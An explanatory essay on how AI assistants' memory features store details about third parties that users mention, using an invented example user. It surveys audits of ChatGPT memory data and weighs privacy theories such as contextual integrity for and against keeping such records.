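# What AI assistants remember about the people their users mention

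## How an assistant comes to remember people its user mentions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep some of what their users tell them and draw on it in later conversations. The companies call this memory and promote it as a convenience, because users don't have to explain their job or diet again. But users often talk about other people too, asking how to word a message to a sister, what to cook for a friend, or whether to go over a boss's head. The assistant's memory of a user therefore also holds details about people who took no part in the conversation, most of whom don't know it happened. The number of people affected could be large, since OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of September 2026, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*.

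Over a few weeks, a hypothetical user named Maya tells her assistant three things in passing. While planning a visit home, she writes that her brother Daniel is in treatment for bipolar disorder and has not told their parents. A few days later, stuck on her yearly self-assessment, she writes that she thinks her manager, Priya, is blocking her promotion. Later, while planning a dinner, she mentions that her friend Leo is allergic to nuts. She never asks the assistant to remember any of this.

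### From a remark to a later answer

The language model itself learns nothing about Daniel when Maya types his name. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three places where information can sit: the model's weights, which training sets and which stay fixed while people chat; the context, meaning the text that the model receives as input for the answer at hand; and external storage, which the product keeps beside the model. Some people believe that a chatbot remembers everything about them and others that it remembers nothing, and Lin traces both beliefs to a failure to keep these places apart. Assistant memory sits in external storage and works by copying stored text back into the context. An assistant that "remembers" is rereading its notes, as two lawyers put it, Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*. (There is a side road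 into the weights. OpenAI may train later models on chats and remembered details from personal accounts unless the user switches that off.)

Researchers have borrowed their names for the steps from psychology. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Memory to AI Memory*, describe human memory as encoding, storage and retrieval, with consolidation as a further process that makes memories last, and they carry the scheme over to AI systems. For an assistant, encoding amounts to extraction: a model reads the conversation and picks out what to store, usually as short sentences about "the user". Maya's remarks might leave these memory records, invented like the rest of the example:

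- "User's brother Daniel is in treatment for bipolar disorder. Their parents do not know."
- "User thinks her manager, Priya, is blocking her promotion."
- "User's friend Leo is allergic to nuts."

Maya asked for none of these memories, which is normal. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* reports that in an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memories, about 96% were created without the user asking.

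Extraction can also attribute a fact to the wrong person. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a memory system that records that the user can eat gluten again. The same mistake with Leo would mean recording his nut allergy as Maya's. The system could also make the reverse mistake and record that Leo has no allergy, which would be worse.

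The system then consolidates what it has stored, or does so at intervals. It compares new items with old ones, merges duplicates, and rewrites what is out of date. If Maya changes teams, the system should record Priya as her former manager. In Loomba and Leong's example, a user moves from Delhi to Chicago, and the assistant should then stop recommending restaurants in Delhi but might keep the fact that the user once lived there. This rewriting keeps the store accurate, but each rewrite could also drop a word like "thinks" from Priya's record.

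The records are then stored under Maya's account. Loomba and Leong stress that this part is ordinary, since the storage is searchable, tied to an identifiable person, and may look much like any company's database of personal information. The identifiable person they mean is the user, so Daniel's diagnosis is stored as an entry in Maya's file.

Assistants commonly retrieve records using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system computes an embedding for every record and for Maya's new message, finds the records that match the message most closely, and adds them to the model's input. A request for dinner ideas can therefore bring up an old note about gluten even if the request never mentions gluten.

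Suppose Maya asks in spring for a menu for Leo's birthday. The assistant retrieves Leo's record because it matches the name and subject of her request, and it suggests a menu without nuts. A week later she asks for help with a speech for her parents' wedding anniversary. Daniel's record is also about family, so his diagnosis may well be included in the model's input too. The effect on the speech is hard to predict. The draft might mention his illness outright, avoid jokes about his moods without giving a reason, or not reflect the record at all. Surfacing means using a stored detail in a later answer or action, whether the assistant mentions the detail or only lets it influence the result.

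### A list, an archive or a profile

Products differ in how much of this path they use, and the differences matter to the people in the records.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a visible list of saved memories. The model wrote them during the conversation, and OpenAI later said it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Each memory had its own line and was stored separately from the chat it came from. OpenAI warned in its launch post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that deleting a chat would not delete its memories. Under this design, Maya can open the list and delete the line about Daniel while keeping the one about Leo. The drawback is that nobody maintains the list, so memories become outdated, and anything the model failed to write down is not remembered.

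An archive needs no extraction, because the product keeps the old conversations and searches them when they seem useful. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes such a search, which is available to paying users of Claude. The user asks what they discussed about some subject, the system looks up matching passages, and the search appears as a step in the chat. The product needs no separate record about Priya. A search would turn up Maya's own words, with "I think" intact, which is more faithful than any summary. It would also turn up whatever else she typed about Priya that evening, including details that any extraction step would have left out.

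The newest design is a profile that the system keeps rewriting. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 alongside the saved list, and on June 4, 2026 it began rolling out a much stronger one, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. "Dreaming" is the company's name for a background process that combines many past conversations into a single, current state of memory. The user doesn't have to ask for anything to be remembered, and OpenAI considers it an advantage that the process picks up context that comes up naturally. The process also updates memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. A roughly fivefold cut in computing cost let OpenAI extend the system to free accounts.

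An invented profile of this sort for Maya might read: "Close to her brother Daniel, who has bipolar disorder. Working toward a promotion despite her manager Priya. Often cooks for friends, including Leo, who can't eat nuts." It is shorter than the three records and easier to use, but it leaves out that Daniel's parents don't know about his condition, the one fact an assistant would need in order to be careful.

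OpenAI says it tests whether this memory carries useful context forward, follows preferences, and stays current. All three tests concern how well the memory serves the user. OpenAI does not list a test for whether a detail about somebody else belongs in the profile.

An assistant can also supply a whole profile to each conversation instead of retrieving only the relevant parts. Claude's older memory, which Anthropic still offers to Enterprise customers, rebuilds a summary every 24 hours and adds it to every new conversation outside a project. If a summary like that includes Daniel's diagnosis, the model receives it even when Maya asks how long to boil an egg. ChatGPT is more selective and looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve the answer.

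The industry has not settled on one design. OpenAI moved from a list to a profile in June 2026. In August, Anthropic went roughly the other way for most users. Its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would stop summarising conversations after they ended and would instead write short, editable files during the chat, one per topic. Files by topic have an advantage for someone like Daniel, because Maya can see what is stored and remove it.

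### What the main products do in late 2026

Most products now mix these designs. ChatGPT's profile draws on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*). Gemini keeps a list of things the user has asked it to save (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*) and also builds a profile from past chats. Since November 2026, users have been able to read and edit that profile as a bulleted summary, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Officially, the summary is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the United States. Microsoft says users manage its consumer Copilot's memory mostly by talking to Copilot. Meta says its assistant saves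 details on request or on its own and shows a "Memory updated" notice each time.

| Product | What the user can view and edit | What switching off does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary to read and correct; a "Don't mention this again" option; for some answers, the sources behind them | Past chats stay, and can feed memory again if the user turns it back on | OpenAI |
| Claude | Topic files to read, edit or delete one by one | "Pause" keeps the files unused; "reset" deletes them for good | Anthropic |
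| Gemini | A summary to rewrite line by line, with a history of changes | No new facts go in; old ones stay | Engadget |
| Copilot | An answer to "What do you know about me?"; items to add or remove by asking | Copilot drops its memories; past conversations stay | Microsoft |
| Meta AI | A list of saved details to delete singly or in bulk | For a single chat, a temporary "Incognito Chat" that began rolling out in 2026 | Meta and Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* |

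ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also have temporary or incognito chats, but these help only users who think to open one beforehand, and Maya had little reason to while planning a trip. Reading the summary afterwards is an imperfect check too. OpenAI warns that its summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, so Maya could find no mention of Daniel in hers and still get an answer that draws on details about him. Deleting an item does not always remove the detail either, since a copy often remains in the original chat.

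Users can also copy a record to another company's assistant. In March 2026 Google began letting people import their memories from other assistants into Gemini, and Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, gives "your sibling's name" as an example of what they can import. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, copies the reply, and pastes that into Gemini. If Maya did this, two companies would hold Daniel's diagnosis.

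Assistants are meant to remember people like Sanglaji's sibling, and the companies present this as a benefit. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, and its announcement gives the example of a manager and how she likes her updates. Google promises insights about "your relationships, and people in your world" to subscribers who connect their mail and photos. Mark Zuckerberg's example, which RetailWire quotes, was that Meta AI remembers his daughters' love of mermaids. OpenAI includes "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences that ChatGPT should follow. ChatGPT can follow that instruction by not mentioning Stan, while still keeping whatever it has stored about him.

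Several companies limit what their assistants remember about sensitive subjects. By default, Claude stores nothing on topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. Microsoft rules out "demographic or other sensitive data" for Copilot in its privacy FAQ. Meta AI may need an explicit request before it saves details on certain topics. But OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

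Anthropic writes of "your health", which leaves it unclear whether the rule covers the health of Maya's brother, Daniel. If it does, the assistant won't save his diagnosis by default. It could also leave out Leo's allergy, which it needs to know to keep him safe at dinner, because an allergy is health information too. Anthropic's own example of something a user might want to switch on is a gluten allergy. The default would allow the record about Priya, because a grievance about a manager is not on the list of sensitive topics, even though that record is the most likely of the three to be false.

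### What the example leaves open

It is not clear that the assistant should keep all of these records. Leo would probably be glad to have his kept. Daniel confided in his sister, and no one asked him whether a company could store what he said on its servers. Priya's record is a guess about her motives, made by someone with a stake in the matter.

If the assistant keeps a record, it also has to decide when to use it. It should account for Leo's allergy in every menu he might eat from. Daniel's diagnosis could help Maya plan a calmer visit home, but it could do real harm if the assistant put it in an email to the whole family and Maya sent the email without rereading it.

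The controls in the table all belong to Maya's account, so Daniel, Priya and Leo can't use them. They get no notice that a record exists, and they have no obvious way to find out except by asking Maya.

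## How much memory stores hold about other people

The best evidence on real memory stores comes from ChatGPT users who downloaded their data and gave it to researchers. In early 2026, a ChatGPT data download still listed each saved memory separately.

Garimella's blog post *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* drew on about 1,200 of these downloads. Of the donors, 766 had saved memories, 12,112 in total. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, labelled each memory along nine dimensions, including whether it contained identifying information about a real person other than the user. It flagged 703 memories (5.8%), belonging to 205 users. These included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, coworkers' opinions of the user, ex-partners' behaviour and doctors' recommendations. Garimella had not expected so much about other people. About 65% of all the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference,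 a project or a working habit.

### What the percentages mean for one user

The 766 users had about 16 memories each on average, of which 5.8%, or just under one per user, were about other people. But 561 of the users (73%) had no such memories, while the other 205 had 3.4 each on average. Maya, with her records on Daniel, Priya and Leo, would be among the 205.

Memories about other people are concentrated in a minority of users. If every user had 16 memories and each had a 5.8% chance of identifying someone else, about 61% of users would have at least one such memory, but only 27% did. Part of this clustering must come from uneven use, since 189 of the 766 users had only one or two memories of any kind. Some of it probably also comes from what people use ChatGPT for, since someone who only asks about code gives it little to store about other people.

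The 27% also excludes donors with no saved memories. When they are included, about one donor in six had a record about another person. The 703 figure counts records rather than people, because one record can cover three children and five can be about the same ex-partner.

### An audit that counts personal data, whoever it belongs to

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit of 2,050 memories that Mint reported on. The 80 participants, mostly from the United States and western Europe, used their right of access under EU data protection law to get their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI. Sixty-five of them had memories, about 32 each. For each memory, the researchers also found the user's message just before it.

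The 96% that Mint reported is the share of these messages with no detected request. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% as containing special-category data, such as data on health or religion. For 35% of participants, the memories included health information.

Some of that health information may be about other people. The researchers presented each memory to the model as "a note about a person" and asked it to classify every piece of personal information, with no field for whose information it was. Daniel's diagnosis therefore counts as health data, and Maya counts as a participant with health information in memory. Dash and colleagues give no separate count of mentioned people, and one can't be calculated from their percentages. Their 28% also isn't comparable with Garimella's 5.8%, because it includes users'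 own names and jobs.

They also checked whether the memories matched what users had typed. GPT-4o classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing the user's words or earlier memories, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. A request for bands like Nirvana, for example, had become "User likes Nirvana." This suggests that ChatGPT usually records what users type faithfully, but it is little evidence that its memories about mentioned people are true. A record that Priya is blocking Maya's promotion would score well because Maya typed it, whether or not it is true.

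### Why one audit finds 4% requested and the other 0.6%

Dash and colleagues counted 4% of memories as user-requested, and Garimella counted 0.6%. Most of the gap probably comes from how they counted.

Dash and colleagues searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save", "note that" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases. Garimella does not explain how this figure was produced, but describes using GPT-5 to label the memories and mentions no search of the users' messages. A saved memory such as "User's friend Leo is allergic to nuts" seldom shows whether anyone asked for it to be saved, so a label based on the memory alone would miss most requests.

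A second analysis of the same donations supports this explanation. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched the users' messages for trigger words in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors. They classed 4.6% of memory updates as requested, close to the figure Dash and colleagues got from a different group of users.

Trigger words are also a rough test because they miss requests in unusual wording. When Zaman and Hoque tried looser matching, it also flagged casual questions such as "do you remember the news?" Still, 4% to 5% is probably more accurate than 0.6%. In all three analyses, more than 95% of memories were unrequested, but none gives a separate figure for memories about other people. Users might ask ChatGPT to remember a friend's allergy more often than a quarrel, but these data don't show whether they do.

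### How far to trust the 5.8%

To check the model's labels, Dash and colleagues had two people label 100 English memories by hand. The two people agreed with each other 88% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time on average. Garimella reports no comparable check and describes the analysis as a first pass that needs manual checking, done in a few hours for under $10.

The 74% doesn't apply directly here, because Garimella used a different model and different labels. But even a small error rate matters when counting rare cases. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 11,400 memories that identify nobody else, that would produce about 230 false cases, a third of the 703.

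Fiction is one likely source of such mistakes. Dash and colleagues print a memory that says somebody is now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, but the message it came from suggests that the user was revising a character in a story. A model could also make the opposite mistake. It might not flag the memory "User's manager is blocking her promotion" because it names nobody, although anyone in Maya's office would know who the manager is.

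A script removed names and contact details from the donors' downloads before upload, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). It missed some, and Garimella still found names in 1,770 memories. The names it did remove could have lowered the count by making mentioned people harder to identify.

**Donors.** Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who do small paid tasks online. Two thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Dash and colleagues required participants to have at least 100 conversations, which selects for heavy users. People whose chats are full of a relative's secrets may be less willing to donate them. If so, both studies would underestimate how often ChatGPT's users in general share other people's secrets.

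Multiplying 27% by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would therefore be a mistake. But even if the true share is far lower, the number of users with stored records about other people could be large. At 1%, it would be 12 million.

**Hidden memory.** The donated data contain only the memories that ChatGPT listed as saved, and assistants can hold more than they list. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) set up accounts for two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They worked 83 personal details into ordinary-looking chats, deleted the chats while leaving memory on, and compared each product's memory page with what the assistant could answer. When asked directly about each detail, the assistants revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the details than their memory pages showed. ChatGPT's page showed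 about 40% of the details, but all the checks together found that it had stored 81%.

Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT stored 86% of the details their invented users mentioned about their families. This is compatible with Garimella's 5.8%, which is the share of a real user's store that is about other people. Jarin and colleagues tested only two invented users, who disclosed far more than most real users would, but their result still suggests that ChatGPT will probably keep much of what a user says about family.

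All of the donated data dates from February 2026 or earlier, before the rollout of OpenAI's rewritten profiles that June. A profile may hold more about other people than the saved list did, or describe them in fewer words. Jarin and colleagues ran their test after the rollout had begun but did not compare the old system with the new one.

Outside researchers will struggle to repeat the audits. Zaman and Hoque write that, to the best of their knowledge, a ChatGPT download no longer contains the memory entries. Their paper covers health information and doesn't give a newer count of mentioned people. They told the labelling model to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user was explicitly asking for someone else.

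### How often users mention other people at all

A store can hold only what reaches the assistant, so it would help to know how much of ordinary chat is about other people. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gives the closest figure, based on 1,242,109 messages from ChatGPT users. A model found personal information in 34.5% of the messages and put 3.95% of that group under family life and relationships, which is about 17,000 messages, or 1.4% of the total.

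The 1.4% figure is probably too low as an estimate of how often people mention others. A complaint about a manager could easily fall under "job and education", the largest category, and a worry about a brother could fall under health. The labels behind the 1.4% and Garimella's 5.8% also differ too much for a comparison to show that ChatGPT disproportionately stores facts about other people.

An earlier attempt shows why counting is hard. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with a free chatbot whose users had agreed to share them. Users pasted in private emails and text messages word for word. One message named a business contact and the price he had agreed to. In another, a user asked whether it was wrong to stop texting a girlfriend who had posted a video with another boy.

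Mireshghallah and colleagues had planned a category for quoted emails and messages, which would have caught many cases like the first. They dropped it because fewer than 70% of the labels they checked by hand were correct. Counting names could not replace the category, because many of the names their software found belonged to characters in stories that users had asked for.

Other research suggests that people now tell chatbots more about their lives. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) followed 300 donors, including the 80 that Dash and colleagues studied, and found that over time they disclosed personal data more often and disclosed more kinds of it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that conversations in which users mainly express themselves, rather than ask for information or hand over a task, grew from a few percent of the total to roughly a fifth or more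 in each of the four countries they studied. People who confide in a chatbot usually mention other people too, so these mentions have probably also increased, but neither team counted them.

### How little research covers mentioned people

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on what happens when an assistant built around one user comes to involve other people. They searched five databases for work published since 2022, screened 3,470 records and, after adding papers from citations and Google Scholar, kept 58 studies. Each study had to link another person's involvement to a specific risk, through evidence or argument. They found 118 such risks and recorded how the other people in each became involved. Some risks involved more than one kind of person, so there were 123 assignments in total.

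| How the other person was involved | Assignments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by sharing an account or receiving the assistant's messages | 100 | 81% |
| Through sensing or presence, for example near a microphone or camera | 15 | 12% |
| Only through information about them | 8 | 7% |

Daniel, Priya and Leo belong in the last row. Even in that row, many of the examples are about mailboxes, calendars and documents that an assistant can open, and few resemble a user's passing remark.

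The table measures researchers' attention. Chen and colleagues caution that their counts do not show how common or serious a risk is in real use, and one study can account for several of the 118. The entry rule also excluded papers that measure disclosure without tying it to a risk of this kind, so the field is probably somewhat larger than eight assignments suggest. The team also did not systematically search non-academic sources, such as the one where Garimella published the count of 703.

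## Who has a claim over what is remembered about a mentioned person

Only Maya can correct or delete the record of Daniel's diagnosis. Whether Daniel should have some claim over the record, and whether that claim would entitle him to a veto or only to some care from Maya, depends on what makes information someone's. One view is that information belongs to the person it describes, and another is that everyone who shares a secret owns it together. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum considers whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from, rather than who owns it.

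### Information that belongs to the person it describes

In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a right to decide how far one's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" reach other people. Charles Fried later defined privacy as the control we have over information about ourselves. Shmatikov quotes both in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. On this view, an AI company shouldn't have the record about Daniel, because he only chose to let Maya know.

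In *Communication Privacy Management Theory*, Petronio, Child and Hall take it as an axiom that people believe they are the sole owners of their private information. Believing this doesn't make it true, and when one fact describes two people, both may claim it. In one of the paper's invented stories, Jamie catches gonorrhoea and confronts Quinn, Jamie's only sexual partner. Quinn tells other people, who mock Jamie on Twitter. When Jamie complains, Quinn answers that the information is about Quinn's health too.

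That doesn't excuse the mockery, but Quinn has a point that Maya could also make. Bipolar disorder is partly inherited, so Daniel's diagnosis is part of Maya's medical history, and a doctor treating her for depression would want to know it. If Daniel owned the fact outright, she would need his permission to tell her doctor.

The record about Priya is harder still. Under Warren and Brandeis's wording, Maya should control it because it reports her opinion, but under Fried's, Priya should because it is about her.

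### Secrets with several owners

In the theory of communication privacy management, which Sandra Petronio set out in a 2002 book, private information can have several owners. When Daniel tells Maya a secret, she becomes an "authorized co-owner", and he expects her to look after it much as a trustee looks after money. They then need rules, and Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, distinguish rules about who else may know, how much they may hear, and how far the confidant may use her own judgement. A rule can be as plain as "don't tell anybody but...", though research is inconsistent on whether confidants obey. When the rules break down, Petronio calls the result turbulence, which can mean anger, lies or a damaged relationship.

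Daniel's rule was that their parents mustn't find out, and he probably said nothing about software. Petronio and colleagues warn that people often get unspoken rules wrong because nobody has talked about them, and this looks like a good example. Maya may feel that asking an assistant about the visit is like thinking aloud, while Daniel may feel that she told a company about it.

The assistant's role in this arrangement is also unclear. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who use companion chatbots such as Replika, and one of them described the information as shared between the user, Replika and the company. Chiu and Foote call this "simulated co-ownership", because the user treats the chatbot as a confidant although it can't negotiate rules or be held responsible for breaking them. This slightly understates what assistants can do in late 2026, since they can follow an instruction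 such as "don't bring up Stan again". But only the user can give that instruction. Daniel can't, so the rules he agreed with Maya reach the assistant only if she passes them on.

Researchers use another term, interdependent privacy, which Franz and Benlian (2022), in *Exploring interdependent privacy*, define as a person's own privacy being affected by other people's decisions. The usual example is a phone app that asks for the owner's address book and so collects the details of everyone in it. The term doesn't settle who owns the information, but it does show the incentive problem, which is that Maya gets the help while Daniel bears most of the risk.

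### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum first set out her theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have no secrets to protect in the ordinary sense. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that this version had two kinds of norms. Norms of appropriateness cover what kind of information fits a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about his body but not his salary. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next.

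The later version is more exact, and privaci.info's *CI Washing Bingo*, a guide to common misuses of the theory, recommends citing it instead of the 2004 article. In Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, privacy means the appropriate flow of personal information, and describing a flow takes five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
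- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information moves, such as "with consent", "in confidence", "required by law" or "with a warrant".

If a description leaves one of these out, people will fill the gap differently and disagree about the case. Consent is only one of many possible conditions. The Internal Revenue Service may learn a taxpayer's income without consent, and a friend who passes on the details of someone's troubled marriage does wrong even if nobody asked for secrecy.

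*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, turns this into a procedure. The analyst describes the flow of information and compares it with the norms of the setting. If the flow fits those norms, the analysis stops. If it breaks them, or if no norm exists yet, the analyst weighs who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purpose of the setting.

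### Daniel's secret and Leo's allergy, parameter by parameter

In the table, "keeping" means the flow that storage makes possible, from the record into Maya's later conversations. Storage alone isn't a flow in Nissenbaum's sense, because nothing passes from one party to another.

| | Daniel: telling | Daniel: keeping | Leo: telling | Leo: keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel | Leo | Leo |
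| Sender | Maya, his sister | The company's memory system | Maya, his host | The company's memory system |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company behind it | Any later chat on Maya's account, and whoever reads the text it produces | The assistant and the company behind it | Any later chat on Maya's account, and whoever reads the text it produces |
| Information type | A diagnosis, and the fact that his parents don't know | Whatever survives in the record, perhaps only the diagnosis | A nut allergy | A nut allergy |
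| Transmission principle | In confidence, for help with one visit | No condition, until someone deletes it | To keep nuts out of his dinner | No stated condition, but later menus serve the same purpose |

Leo's case is easy. Hosts tell whoever is cooking about a guest's allergies, usually without asking the guest, and Leo presumably told Maya about his allergy so that she would act on it. He would also expect her to remember. The company is an unfamiliar recipient, but he has little to complain about unless it uses the record for something other than keeping nuts off his plate, such as selling it to an insurer. How the record is used therefore matters separately from whether it is stored, and the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", partly because one company can get another's data by buying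 that company.

In Daniel's case, it is unclear whether Maya should even tell the assistant about his illness. A sister may surely talk over her brother's illness with a therapist, and probably with her husband, but people disagree on whether an assistant is more like a therapist or a stranger who keeps records. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. Participants applied opposite norms to the same disclosure, depending on whether they thought of the assistant as a nonjudgmental listener or as a company that holds data. Whether they told it more or less than they would tell a person also depended on which they had in mind. But they were deciding what to share about their own disabilities, while Maya is deciding for Daniel, who might see the assistant differently than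 she does.

Storing what a user says about someone seems worse than the user saying it. Taheri and colleagues point out that memory changes the transmission principle, the terms on which information is shared, because something a user said in passing for one task becomes lasting and available for every task. Daniel's diagnosis came up because of one visit home, but once it is stored, the assistant can also draw on it for the anniversary speech. Someone who confides in a sister relies on her judgment about when to mention it, and a record that has lost the words about their parents doesn't preserve any of that judgment.

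The purpose of the setting also counts against keeping the record. Nissenbaum argues that medical confidentiality protects more than the patient's feelings, because patients who fear leaks will lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes medicine work less well for everybody. Families may be similar. If Daniel learns that what he tells Maya ends up in her assistant's memory, he may tell her less, and she will be less able to help him. This is a guess about how people would react, but it gives Maya her own reason to care where the record goes.

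Contextual integrity also has a weakness, because it starts from a presumption in favour of existing norms. Nissenbaum expects critics to object that norms often last because they suit the powerful. If a family keeps quiet about a violent father, a daughter who tells an assistant about him breaks the family's norm, but she is right to do so. Nissenbaum's procedure can reach that conclusion because it evaluates any breach, but the conclusion then rests entirely on moral values. The ownership view does worse here, since the violence is information about the father and he would get a veto.

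Even so, contextual integrity best explains why Leo's record seems harmless and Daniel's doesn't, although both are health information about somebody else. It gives a mentioned person a claim to have others respect the terms on which the information was passed on. Where nobody has settled those terms, it lists things to weigh but doesn't determine the answer.

### The case for keeping the records

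The argument for letting an assistant keep records like Maya's runs as follows:

- People may talk about their own lives, to software as well as to other people.
- Their lives include other people.
- A helper that remembers serves them better than one that forgets.
- Diaries and friends remember too, and nobody thinks this wrongs the people mentioned.

So an assistant may keep records about the people its users mention.

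It is hard to deny that people may talk about their lives, and Nissenbaum wouldn't deny it, since her theory has no presumption in favour of withholding information. But the right to talk belongs to the speaker. Maya may tell a taxi driver about Daniel if she is upset, but that doesn't by itself entitle the taxi firm to open a file on him.

Users' lives plainly also include other people, but that leaves open how much users need to say about them. The disabled people Taheri and colleagues interviewed mostly stated a need and left out the diagnosis, for example by asking for places without stairs. Maya could have written that her brother finds big family evenings hard. But worried people don't edit themselves like this, and they shouldn't have to. Sometimes the diagnosis is central to the question, as when someone asks how to talk to a brother who hasn't slept for three days. The premise therefore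 supports telling an assistant quite a lot about Daniel in a conversation, but it gives much less support for the assistant keeping all of it afterwards.

Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, argues that people will find assistants more useful the more personal they are, and that users should control the memory because they are the experts on their own lives. Users do seem to value being remembered. Several of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed worried more about a company losing their data than about it having too much. But Maya is not the expert on Daniel's life. The benefit also varies a lot from record to record. Usually memory saves the user from retyping a sentence, but Leo's record would let the assistant take the nuts into account even on an evening when Maya had forgotten about them.

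### Diaries and friends

Only the comparison with diaries and friends concerns keeping what someone said about a third person, so the argument depends heavily on it. The comparison has some force, since diarists write about their relatives without asking permission, and a friend who hears about Daniel over dinner can't help remembering. An assistant differs from both in several ways, though some of the differences are smaller than they seem.

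A company holds what an assistant remembers about someone, so its staff may be able to read it, unlike a paper diary kept in a drawer. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) describes the American case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, which was settled in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission found that employees and contractors could watch customers' videos without consent, and that some had downloaded them for their own use. The people in such videos included neighbours and delivery workers who had never been Ring's customers. But companies also store online diaries and emails that mention other people, so anyone who objects to assistant memory on this ground alone has to object to those too.

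**The system chose what to save.** A diarist deciding whether to write down Daniel's diagnosis can think of him and stop. ChatGPT users usually had no such chance, since they had asked for fewer than one in twenty of its saved memories. This seriously weakens the comparison with a diary. It weakens the comparison with a friend less, because a friend doesn't decide what to remember either.

**The record doesn't fade.** Ten years after hearing about Daniel's worst year, a friend will have half forgotten it and met him at a few barbecues. Chiu and Foote argue that an assistant's exact memory leaves no room for such gradual revision. Memory isn't quite exact in products that keep rewriting their profiles, but rewriting may lose the wrong things. Maya's invented profile kept the diagnosis but lost the warning about the parents. Diaries don't fade either, so this difference mainly weakens the comparison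 between an assistant and a friend.

**Others can search or demand the records.** Courts can order people to produce a diary or testify about a conversation. They can also reach an assistant's records, which are easier to search. A lawyer in a family dispute would have to read years of diaries to find Daniel, but might only need to ask an assistant "what do you know about Daniel?" The demand can also go to the company rather than to Maya. Liu and colleagues list law enforcement among the outside parties with whom home camera makers may share footage of bystanders.

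The defence therefore relies on the comparison with a friend to justify remembering unasked, and on the comparison with a diary to justify a permanent written record. Neither comparison justifies both, because people choose what to write in a diary, and friends don't keep a permanent written record of everything you say about your brother. You would probably stop confiding in a friend who kept such a record.

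Friends also face consequences for gossip, and one of Chiu and Foote's interviewees remarked that people who tell secrets soon lose friends. Another felt safer with Replika than with people, because a bot has nobody to tell. For Daniel, this makes assistants safer than mutual friends, but less so once the assistant drafts emails to the whole family.

A better comparison may be the family history in a medical file. A doctor who asks Maya about her relatives will note that her brother Daniel has bipolar disorder and keep the note for years. Nobody asks Daniel's permission, but hardly anybody objects, because the note serves a narrow purpose, Maya's treatment, and the doctor has a duty to keep it confidential. An assistant that kept Daniel's record on similar terms would have a decent defence, but a general profile that can be used in any conversation doesn't meet those terms.

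### The case against

The opposing argument is shorter:

- Daniel told Maya on certain terms.
- A company that keeps the record holds it on other terms, which he never accepted.
- Nobody should keep personal information on terms that the person it describes hasn't accepted.

So an assistant should keep nothing about a mentioned person who hasn't agreed to it.

Daniel set terms, but his case is special because he confided in someone. Maya inferred from what she saw at work that Priya was blocking a promotion. Priya never told her this, so there were no terms to break. Much of what people say about others is inferred in this way. If Priya has a complaint, it is mainly that the record may be false.

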